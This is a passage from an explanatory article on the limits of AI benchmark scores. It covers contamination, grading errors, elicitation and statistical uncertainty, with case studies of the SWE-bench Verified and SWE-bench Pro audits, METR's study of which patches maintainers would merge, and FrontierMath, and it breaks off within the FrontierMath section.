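# Honest Evaluation of AI Capabilities: Private, Fresh and Real-Task Tests and Their Limits

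## What a benchmark score claims and how it can mislead

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring answers, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Much of what the public hears about the abilities of large language models (the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) comes from benchmarks. Companies release models with tables of percentage scores. Customers use these scores to help choose products, and governments use them to help judge how dangerous a model might be. The tasks range from school arithmetic to repairing software. Each task or question is called an item. The grader, which decides whether an answer is right, can be an answer key, a set of software tests, a human expert or another model.

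Suppose a company tests its new model on 500 university physics problems and the model gets 410 right. The company announces a score of 82% and adds that the model "can do university physics". The score depends on the model, its scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts) and the grader. Something can go wrong at any step from the problems to the company's claim, usually without anyone lying.

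### Items the model has already met

A model can score well on a benchmark because it has already seen the answers. Contamination means that the model was trained on the benchmark's questions, answers or close copies of them. Developers train models on text from much of the web, where people post and discuss benchmark questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a group of open-source models, notes that contamination can also come from artificial training data built from benchmark problems and from public datasets that include the test portion of a benchmark.

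Developers do filter benchmark text out of their training data. The K2-Horizon team searched its data for runs of eight consecutive text units that also occur in any of 208 benchmarks, and found few. Even in the worst source, only 0.026% of documents matched. The team then deleted the matches only for the 18 benchmarks whose results it reports, so tests of the models on the other 190 may be contaminated. It also concedes that its filter will miss paraphrased or translated items.

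In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", meaning texts that share the logical core of a test item but are worded differently. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one such duplicate, and so did 76% of a set of problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces. No single filter they tried, including several that developers have used on recent models, removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The CodeForces figure is more troubling, because MBPP's exercises are so elementary (one is to write a function that flattens a nested list) that any large collection of code is bound to contain them.

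Outsiders can rarely check any of this for a commercial model because they can't see its training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) counted 23 models whose developers published scores on public tests without adequate figures on how much those tests overlapped with the training data.

A model can also become good at a test without seeing any of its items. Developers can train it on thousands of problems in the same style, and it learns patterns specific to that format. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced a similar effect on a small scale. They split a benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 on copies of one half and tested it on both. On MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on the unseen half, as much as on the seen half. On TrueDetective, a related benchmark they chose for comparison, accuracy stayed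 flat. The model seems to have improved at MuSR without improving at reasoning more generally. But the comparison is limited because Olmo 3 scores 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may be too hard to show a modest improvement.

### How many attempts, and with what help

Language models answer with some randomness, so a model can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines pass@k as the chance that a model gets at least one correct solution in k attempts. If a model solves an item half the time, its pass@4 on that item is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.

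Real benchmarks mix easy questions with ones the model can't solve, which narrows the gap between the two kinds of score, but the gap stays large. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol four attempts at each of 116 physics questions. The model averaged 78.7% across attempts, but scored 91.4% when a question counted as solved if any of the four attempts succeeded. A reader of the invented 82% needs to know which kind of score it is. Even if it is an average, it doesn't show whether the model always solves the same 410 of the 500 problems or solves each one about four times in five, and a user would want to treat those two models very differently.

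Picking the best complete run has a similar effect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. A developer who runs the test several times and publishes only the best result therefore gets a higher score without improving the agent. Testing many variants of a model and publishing only the best one's score can have the same effect.

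Scores can also be too low. Elicitation is the effort testers put into prompts, tools and computing budget to get a model's best performance, and weak elicitation makes a capable model look poor. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, reports in its post *why benchmarking is hard* that switching the scaffold alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It also reports that some companies hosting open models returned empty or cut-off answers, or refused requests because of traffic limits, and its experiment counted each of these failures as a wrong answer.

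Computing budget matters at least as much. Testers measure it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens lifted performance on software tasks by about 25%. One simulated cyberattack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Models run out of budget first on long tasks, so a tight limit hides the abilities that safety testers most want to find. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget.

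Good elicitation can be hard to tell apart from generous counting. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper behind that post, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition, the models learned after each submission whether it was correct, and the attempt ended at the first right answer. The resulting score is a fair picture of what a model can do when a user could check answers just as easily, for instance by running code. For a physics problem with an unknown answer, it is closer to pass@k with a very large k. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation "is really just a claim about a testing configuration."

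### A grader that gets it wrong

In one problem from the benchmark PHYBench, a rope ties three balls together while a fourth rests on top of them, and the solver must find the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The answer key has √6P/18. The two are equal (multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second), but the grading program scores how closely two formulas match as written, and it gave GPT-5.6-Sol's answer a score of zero.

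Ansari and colleagues had physicists review apparent failures like this one on six benchmarks. Their most quoted result concerns the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written problems, where GPT-5.6-Sol's average rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit. Nearly all of that rise comes from having fewer questions. The physicists discarded flawed ones, which cut the set from 202 to 116, while the number of right answers changed little, from about 96 (47.3% of 202) to about 91 (78.7% of 116). They also reviewed only questions the model had failed every time, so a flawed question that it had "passed" would have stayed in.

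Their evidence on CritPt, a set of expert-written problems from across current physics, is better. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on 56 of the problems with their original wording, as graded by the physicists, compared with a published score of 32.3% on all 70. Even if the model had failed all 14 missing problems, its published score would be equivalent to only about 40% on the other 56. The physicists worked out their own answer key without access to the official one, so errors in their key could explain part of the gap, but hardly most of it.

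Other benchmarks have similar faults. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. Anthropic then found, among other problems, a grader that rejected "96.12" because the answer key listed 96.124991…. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%.

All of these errors lowered scores, but errors that raise scores may be going unnoticed, because developers have much more reason to investigate their models' failures than their successes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined ten benchmarks for AI agents and found that seven had flaws in their tasks and seven had flaws in how they check outcomes. A broken grader can also produce plausible scores. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) traced several faults on two public rankings, including a grader that had never run but whose output looked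 like any other result.

### From "82%" to "can do physics"

Even if the 82% comes from fresh items, a fair average and a sound grader, the company still has to justify a claim about "university physics" from results on 500 problems. That claim depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks this kind of inference into steps, from a phenomenon of interest, to a task that stands in for it, to a metric that scores the task, to a claim about the phenomenon.

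They use GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, as an example. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. They judge GSM8K broadly valid as a test of grade-school mathematics. Treating a GSM8K score as a measure of "logical reasoning" in general is a problem, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and nobody has separated the three. Exams written for students without calculators also use numbers that work out neatly, so a model's success on them does not predict how it handles messier numbers. The invented physics test could easily have this fault, and it leaves out laboratory work and deciding which problem to solve.

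Bean and colleagues worked with 29 experts to review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only about half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measures what its makers intended, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. When two experts rated the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

### The error that statistics can measure

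There is also plain luck. Another 500 problems of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible items. The quantity of interest is the model's average over that whole population, and the score is an estimate of it. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. For a proportion p on n independent items it is

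SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.82 × 0.18/500) ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, here about 3.4 points, so it runs from 78.6% to 85.4%. Because n sits under a square root, halving the interval takes four times as many problems.

Comparisons between models are even less certain. Suppose a second model scores 79% on a test of the same size. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 2.5 points, so the 95% interval for the 3-point lead is roughly −2 to +8. If both models answered the same 500 items, Miller recommends comparing them item by item, which cancels some of the noise because the same items tend to be hard for different models. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results, the margin falls from 4.9 points to about 3.5, which is still larger than the lead,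 so the lead could be due to chance.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, but physics problems often come in several parts, and a model that misreads the set-up gets them all wrong. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for such clusters tripled the standard error. The same effect here would widen the margin of error from plus or minus 3.4 points to about plus or minus 10.

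The interval doesn't account for errors from the earlier parts of this chain, such as contamination, a bad answer key or a low token limit. These shift the score, and adding items only narrows the interval around the wrong number. Hardware also affects the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical computer tasks, under six settings for memory and processing power. The score differed by 6 points between the strictest setting and no limit. The interval also assumes that items are sampled at random, which is doubtful because only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used random sampling for any of their items. A rough interval is still better than none, but only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

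### Keeping the items away from the model

Most attempts at honest measurement begin by restricting who sees the test items. A public test set is open to anyone. A private test set is unpublished and known only to the benchmark's maintainers and those they choose to show. A held-out set is withheld from the developer being tested, even if that developer has seen the rest of the benchmark. Private and held-out sets are easy to confuse, but a private set that the maintainers show to one company is still private and no longer held out for that company. A dynamic benchmark instead regularly replaces its items or generates new ones, which can also delay saturation, the state in which a benchmark no longer separates the best models.

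Maintainers who publish their test items can mark every file with a canary string, a unique marker that is usually a long random identifier. *BetterBench* (2024) explains that developers can search their training data for the string and drop any document that contains it, and that outsiders can check whether a finished model can reproduce it. Filtering depends entirely on the developer's willingness to do it, and it fails when someone copies a question to a forum without the marker. As for outside checks, jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a base version of GPT-4 could both reproduce the canary of BIG-bench, a large public benchmark. That alone is weak evidence that they were trained on the benchmark's files, because web pages about the canary quote it too. But the GPT-4 version also reproduced long stretches of code from several BIG-bench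 tasks. A sturdier alternative is to encrypt the test files and publish the key, which keeps out automatic web crawlers but not a person determined to read the files.

Machine-learning competitions once had simpler ways to keep test answers hidden. For the Netflix Prize, which began in 2006, Netflix released a large set of film ratings and withheld others. Teams submitted predictions, saw their score on one part of the withheld ratings, and competed for the money on another part, for which they never got scores. The organisers of the ImageNet image-recognition challenge gave teams the test photographs but kept the labels on their own server and limited how often anyone could submit. In 2015 they barred a team from the Chinese company Baidu that had submitted about 200 times in half a year, enough to tune a system to the hidden labels. These arrangements worked because the organisers supplied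 the training data and teams sent in their answers without seeing the key. Developers of language models instead gather training data from the web at large, so nobody outside can say what is in it, and Spiesberger and colleagues remark that for such models true hold-out "has never been tried". Companies also rarely hand over their best models, so evaluators have to send the questions to the company's servers. They keep the answer key, but a company that has the questions can pay experts to answer them. For open models, Epoch AI notes, evaluators with private questions may prefer an outside host, since the developer's own service often gives weaker guarantees of data security. For closed models they often have no such choice, and after the first run the questions remain held out only if the company keeps its word not to use them.

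## SWE-bench: real software bugs with public answers

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real bugs in real software. It became the standard measure of AI coding even though its problems and answers have been on the public web from the start. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it because the coding tests of the time mostly asked for a few self-contained lines, whereas a working programmer may have to find one small error in a very large program.

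### From a bug report to a test item

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. A user who finds a bug in a project opens an "issue" that describes it. Somebody then writes a fix and submits it as a "pull request", and the project's maintainers (the people responsible for its code) decide whether to merge it. Careful contributors include automated tests that fail before the fix and pass after it.

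Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the 2,294 cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

For each item, the model gets the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the project's code from before the fix, which averages about 438,000 lines. The model must write a patch, a set of edits to the code, without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some are fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass after the human fix, so they check that the bug is gone. The others are pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the human fix, so they check that the model hasn't broken anything else. An item counts as solved only if the patch passes every test.

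The design saves work because the projects' own programmers had already written the tests that grade each fix. But they wrote those tests to confirm one particular fix, so a different correct fix may fail. The human fix (the "gold patch"), the tests and the discussion around them are also on GitHub, which language model developers use for training data.

To address contamination, Jimenez and colleagues planned to keep adding new issues. They also compared scores on issues from before and after 2023, which were about the same for most models. This was weak reassurance, because the models had few successes that memorization could have explained. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the issues, and under 5% even when it was given the right files to edit.

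### How 1,699 problems became 500

OpenAI used SWE-bench to help judge how dangerous its models might become, and noticed that some tasks were nearly impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reports that the library ignores an option called "copy". The hidden test passes only if the model's fix warns that the option is out of date, in the exact words the project's programmers agreed on in a discussion the model can't see.

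OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to weed out such items from a random sample of 1,699 in the benchmark. Three developers labelled each item separately, rating from 0 to 3 how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix. A rating of 2 or more from any of them was enough to remove the item. They flagged 38.3% of items for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Together with other faults, this removed 68.3% of the items and left about 540. To make a final set of 500, OpenAI kept as many as it could of the items that would take a developer more than an hour, then chose the rest at random. Even so, only 45 of the 500 are that long, and 196 should take less than 15 minutes.

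These 500 items are SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored 33.2% on them, up from 16% on the original benchmark. Part of the rise came from an easier mix of items, but scores also rose among items of similar difficulty, as expected if the developers had removed impossible items at every level of difficulty.

### The audit of February 2026

For the next eighteen months, companies led their announcements with their Verified scores. Then progress slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, and published its findings in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

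OpenAI had run its o3 model 64 times and picked out the 138 items that it did not consistently solve. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each item, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests were so strict that they rejected many working fixes. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentions. Another 5.1% had other serious faults.

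One of the overly strict items, pylint-4551, comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user asks for the tool's diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The original fix added a helper function called get_annotation, which the hidden tests import, but the bug report doesn't mention it. A model that solves the problem but calls its function something else fails, because the test file crashes before any test runs.

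In an item from sympy, a mathematics library, the original pull request fixed three issues with one function. The description covers only one of them but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the bug they were told about and failed the tests for the other two.

This implies a rough ceiling on the score. If 59.4% of the 138 problems, or 82, are unsolvable and the rest of the benchmark is sound, a model can legitimately solve at most 418 of the 500, or about 84%. The best score, 80.9%, is about 404 problems, which leaves only about 14 solvable problems unsolved. That gap is about 3 points, and a single agent's score can vary by that much between runs.

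This ceiling is approximate. It could be too high, because OpenAI audited only the items that o3 had trouble with. It could also be too low, because a model can sometimes pass an unfair item by happening to make the same choice as the original programmer, especially when the surrounding code suggests it.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) estimated how often an item's tests require more than its description does. They asked two language models to judge each item and counted it as too strict only if both agreed. On items whose status was already known, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 117 items in the whole of Verified. Agents can still pass some of these, and the 30 best agents solved 31% of them on average, compared with 88% of the others. This is why the best agents had already scored above 77%, which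 would be the maximum if no flagged item could be solved.

Aggarwal and Hu also measured how many good patches the strict tests had rejected. They had a model loosen the tests on flagged items, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets some bad patches through, so for comparison they made the model loosen tests on unflagged items too, where only 29% passed. If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the top 30 agents would gain 33 to 60 items, or up to 12 percentage points, which they call an upper limit. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so the regrading was not fully independent of its judgments.

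### Wrong patches that pass

Tests can also be too lenient, which raises scores. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a program that checks for this. It writes tests for code that the existing tests never run, then creates plausible but wrong patches and writes more tests to catch them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of such work, reports that the new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the old ones, or about 20%.

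Estimates of this error have grown as methods for finding it have become more aggressive. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier figures of 7.8% for three systems on SWE-bench Verified and 12.75% for an early GPT-4 agent. *SWE-Proof* (2026) estimates it at 26.8%, using an automated auditor that tries to write a test that the agent's patch fails but the gold patch passes.

The higher figures are somewhat doubtful, because a patch can behave differently from the gold patch where the bug report leaves the right behaviour open. A new test that rejects a patch for such a difference makes the same mistake as the test that looks for get_annotation. SWE-ABS reports this fault in its own new tests, which depended on details of the gold patch for 53 of the 500 items and had to be revised or removed.

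If a fifth of passing patches are wrong, about 16 points of an 80% score come from wrong patches. That is close to the 12 points a model may lose when strict tests reject correct patches. The two errors could largely cancel out on average, but they might not for a particular model, and a buyer still couldn't tell which of its patches to trust.

### Asking models for memorised answers

The other half of OpenAI's audit tested for contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models for memorized information about each item: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the item's number, description, gold patch and tests, and it had 15 turns with each model and could change its approach after every turn. Another model judged how much new, item-specific information the answers contained, and a further check on the worst cases confirmed that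 GPT-5 hadn't revealed the solution in its questions.

All three models had memorised some items. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the number of an item from Django (a toolkit for building websites), recited details of the bug report and the gold patch, including the exact pattern the fix uses to check usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another fix had changed and quoted a programmer's comment from it word for word. GPT-5.2 produced the essential lines of a fix from a snippet of the description.

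OpenAI published examples of models reciting fixes but didn't report how many of the 500 items each model could recite. A model that can recite a fix when questioned may also be able to work it out without remembering it, so recitation alone doesn't show how much memory raises the score.

A second observation comes closer to showing that. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, from Django, the tests check for a new setting called edit_only, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced a setting of that name around version 4.1, and the model added the setting to pass the hidden tests. A programmer given the bug report at the time could not have known this, because version 4.1 did not exist yet. The 31 items are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score rose over the preceding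 six months. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same.

Later, in the most informative experiment on this question, Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised the projects (*Schrödinger's Code Repository*, 2026). They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions (a class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), shuffled the order of the code and rewrote the parts near the bug to do the same thing in a different way. The bug remained, and the same tests still graded the fix. Scores on Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models. When they disguised items that date from after the models' release, scores held steady. If the disguise had simply made the work harder, scores should have fallen there too.

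This is good evidence that something other than skill raises Verified scores, but weaker evidence that the cause is memorised answers. The models may have learned Django's layout as a long-serving contributor would, and renaming everything would remove the benefit of that knowledge too. If the newer items come from less famous projects, renaming would affect them less because the models had less such knowledge to begin with. The four models were also mostly small and cheap, so the effect on the strongest agents could be different.

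*BenchChecker* (2026) instead removes the items that look contaminated. The solve rates of the top ten agents on Verified then fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms, or about 9 points for an 80% score. On items that take a developer one to four hours, all ten rates fell by more than 20%, although Verified has few such items.

Some answers leak through the issue text or comments rather than through training data. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an early manual study in which about a third of successful patches were for items where the solution already appeared there.

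### SWE-bench Pro and its three splits

When OpenAI gave up on Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to fix both problems. Their tasks require bigger code changes, averaging 107 lines across four files. People rewrote the task descriptions and added a list of requirements and, where relevant, the names of the functions the tests use, which should prevent cases like get_annotation.

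SWE-Bench Pro divides its 1,865 items into three splits to guard against contamination. The public split has 731 items from 11 open-source projects, which anyone can download. The held-out split has 858 items from 12 other open-source projects, which Scale AI keeps private for later checks. The commercial split has 276 items from the private code of 18 startups, and Scale AI publishes the scores but not the items.

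The open-source projects all use copyleft licences, which oblige anyone who builds on the code and distributes the result to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage companies from training on the code, but that is a guess about how companies will respond to legal risk, and a licence cannot keep code out of a training set. The commercial split is better protected because its code was never on the public web.

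Deng and colleagues ran the same models with the same scaffold on the public and commercial splits.

| Model | Public split | Commercial split | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

Every model does worse on the code it can't have seen. The difference may not be the amount that contamination adds to scores, though Scale AI leans towards that reading. The company's announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), calls the commercial results a more realistic measure of generalisation.

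But the two splits contain different bugs in different programs. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the complexity of company code. Difficulty varies widely between projects even within the public split, where models solve under 10% of the items from some projects and certain models solve more than half of those from others. The company code comes from 18 startups and the public code from 11 open-source projects, so a few difficult codebases could produce the whole gap.

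Chance also affects the size of these drops. By the method from the previous section, the 95% interval is about 3 to 14 points for GPT-5's drop and just below zero to about 10 points for Claude Opus 4.1's. The true intervals are wider because items from the same project form clusters.

The held-out split would make a fairer comparison with the public split, since Deng and colleagues designed it to mirror the public one. If a model did much better on the public items, its developer had probably tuned it to them. The comparison would still miss some contamination, because the held-out projects are also open source. Scale AI keeps secret only which fixes it chose, so a model may have trained on the projects' code and the fixes themselves.

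### An 80% score on a benchmark that is 30% broken

The best score on the public split rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark as well and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026.

An automated filter first checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 items as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged items in two ways. In one review, AI agents examined each item several times in its software environment, and a researcher made the final decision. This review labelled 200 items broken, or 27.4% of the split. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each item and labelled 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the result as "about 30%". Neither review covered the 445 items that the filter did not flag, so both counts omit any faults there.

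The faults were mostly familiar, such as overly strict tests and descriptions that left out something the tests checked. Some descriptions pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. Other items had tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. Deng and colleagues had employed people to prevent these faults, but their workflow evidently wasn't enough. OpenAI retracted its recommendation to adopt SWE-Bench Pro five months after making it.

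A model can score 80.3% even though about 30% of the items are broken, because it can pass some of the broken ones. That score means it passed 587 items. By the agents' count, only 531 items are sound, so at least 56 of the items it passed were broken. By the engineers' count, 482 are sound, so at least 105 were broken. The model therefore passed at least 28% of the broken items by the agents' count and at least 42% by the engineers'. If it missed one sound item in ten, it must have passed more than half of the broken ones.

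Lenient tests account for part of this. The engineers chose "tests cover too little" as the main fault for 9.4% of the split, or about 69 items, and the agents chose it for 4.1%, or about 30. Even if the model passed all of those, at least 36 of its passes by the engineers' count, or 26 by the agents', were on items whose main fault should make them harder. Some of these passes were probably lucky or well-informed guesses, since the best agents also passed nearly a third of the items on Verified that Aggarwal and Hu flagged as too strict.

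Others may come from memory. OpenAI questioned models in February and found less memorisation on Pro than on Verified, and no model could recite a complete gold patch. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that by April OpenAI was attaching a note to its Pro score about other laboratories' "evidence of memorization", and that Anthropic made a similar admission about both Verified and Pro in a footnote to its release of Claude Opus 4.7.

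So the 80.3% is arithmetically possible, but at least a tenth to a fifth of the model's passes came from items that OpenAI considers broken. Broken items would account for at most 34 points of the 57-point rise from 23.3%, even if the early model had solved none of them and the later model had solved all of them.

Readers have to take OpenAI's counts largely on trust. As Ganhotra points out, OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual items, so nobody can recompute the scores without the broken ones. OpenAI also competes on these benchmarks. Aggarwal and Hu provide some independent support, as their two judges flagged 35% of the public split for overly strict tests alone. But they had no set of Pro items known to be fair, so the judges' false-alarm rate on Pro is unknown.

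### What maintainers would merge

Both audits check whether the tests correctly identify working code, but a project's maintainers want more than working code before they merge a patch. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported how maintainers responded to patches it showed them.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (which produces documentation) and one from pytest (which runs tests). They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's issues. Five models wrote the patches, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 (2025). The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch.

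They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68% of them, even though the projects had once merged them all. Reviewers differ in taste, and standards change over time. A model whose patches were as good as the human ones would therefore also have scored about 68%, so that is a fairer standard than 100%.

METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. Suppose a hypothetical model passes the automated grader on 70% of issues, but maintainers would merge its patches on only 34%. Its adjusted merge rate is 0.34 ÷ 0.68, or 50%. The 70% needs no adjustment because the grader accepts every human patch by construction, so the gap shrinks from 36 points to 20.

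Across the five real models, the gap averaged 24.2 points with the adjustment (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 without it. According to METR, about half of the patches that pass the tests would not be merged, even after allowing for noise in the reviews. Sometimes the maintainers objected to style or to code that ignored the project's conventions. In other cases the patch broke something else or did not fix the bug, which fits the evidence that SWE-bench's tests let wrong patches through.

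The adjustment is reasonable but rests on only 47 patches, so the 95% interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%. The invented model's 50% could be anything from 42% to 62%, and METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers are equally inconsistent in judging human and AI patches. METR notes that they may have recognised some of the human patches, which had been in their projects for years. If so, the 68% is too high, and the true gap is smaller.

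METR also counted any patch that failed the automated tests as one that maintainers would reject, although OpenAI found that many of those tests fail good code. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 issues, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch for only one of the issues. The sample is small, and the two groups asked different questions. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that would fail a working patch, whereas METR's maintainers decided whether they wanted the patch in their project, and they might reject a working patch because its code is clumsy.

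METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of mergeable work, because the agents had one attempt each, while a human contributor would get comments and try again. Better prompts might fix many of the complaints about style. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025. METR also found that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it regards this as weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, well within the noise, when only the models that were the best of their time are included.

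The study does undermine the simplest reading of a Verified score, which is that a model scoring 60% can fix 60% of a project's bugs.

### The tests that developers report now

After its second audit, OpenAI called for experienced developers to write benchmark tasks from scratch instead of collecting them from GitHub's history. It had already cited GDPval, its test of professional work, as an example of privately written tasks. Private tasks are harder to memorise but can be just as faulty. FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, has also had errors.

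Companies now announce coding scores from a changing mix of tests. OpenAI's September 2026 release page, *GPT-6 Astra*, prominently features Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version of the set of technical computer tasks that Anthropic used to measure the effect of hardware. For GPT-6.2 in November, OpenAI also cited Cognition's benchmark FrontierCode 2.0. According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the cheaper of the two new models came within half a point of the other on that test, at about a fifth of the cost.

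Developers also report results on their own tests. Ganhotra lists several from earlier in 2026, including OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and its predecessor 68.5%. OpenAI did not describe the test items or give results for other companies' models. An internal test may well be free of contamination, but nobody outside the company can check that or anything else about it.

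FrontierCode is the closest of these to METR's question, since it tries to measure whether a maintainer would merge the code. Maintainers of open-source projects write criteria for each task, covering design and thoroughness as well as correctness. A solution earns points for each criterion it meets, but scores zero if it fails any marked as essential. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra second with 42.8%. The same models scored 54.6% and 53.3% on version 1.1, which has smaller tasks and lower standards. The new version therefore leaves more room for improvement and separates them slightly better.

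Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in which abilities a coding test rewards. Its method also depends on the judgment of individual maintainers, which can vary. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so another maintainer might well have written different criteria for the same task.

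## FrontierMath: a private mathematics test paid for by a company it tests

SWE-bench took its items from public code, so the answers were public too. Epoch AI paid mathematicians to write new problems for FrontierMath and kept nearly all of them private. When it announced the benchmark in November 2024, leading models could answer over 90% of the questions in older mathematics tests such as GSM8K, but none of the six models it tried solved more than 2% of FrontierMath.

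### How mathematicians write the problems and a program grades them

More than 60 mathematicians, including several Fields Medal winners, took part in *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program can check exactly, such as a large whole number or a matrix. Other experts reviewed each problem for mistakes and ambiguity, and checked that a solver who skipped the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer.

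The first 300 problems fall into three tiers of difficulty, from hard undergraduate questions (Tier 1) to exploratory questions for an advanced graduate student (Tier 3). In July 2025 Epoch AI added 50 research-level problems as Tier 4. The problem writers were mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Each writer spent a few weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into one problem with a checkable answer.

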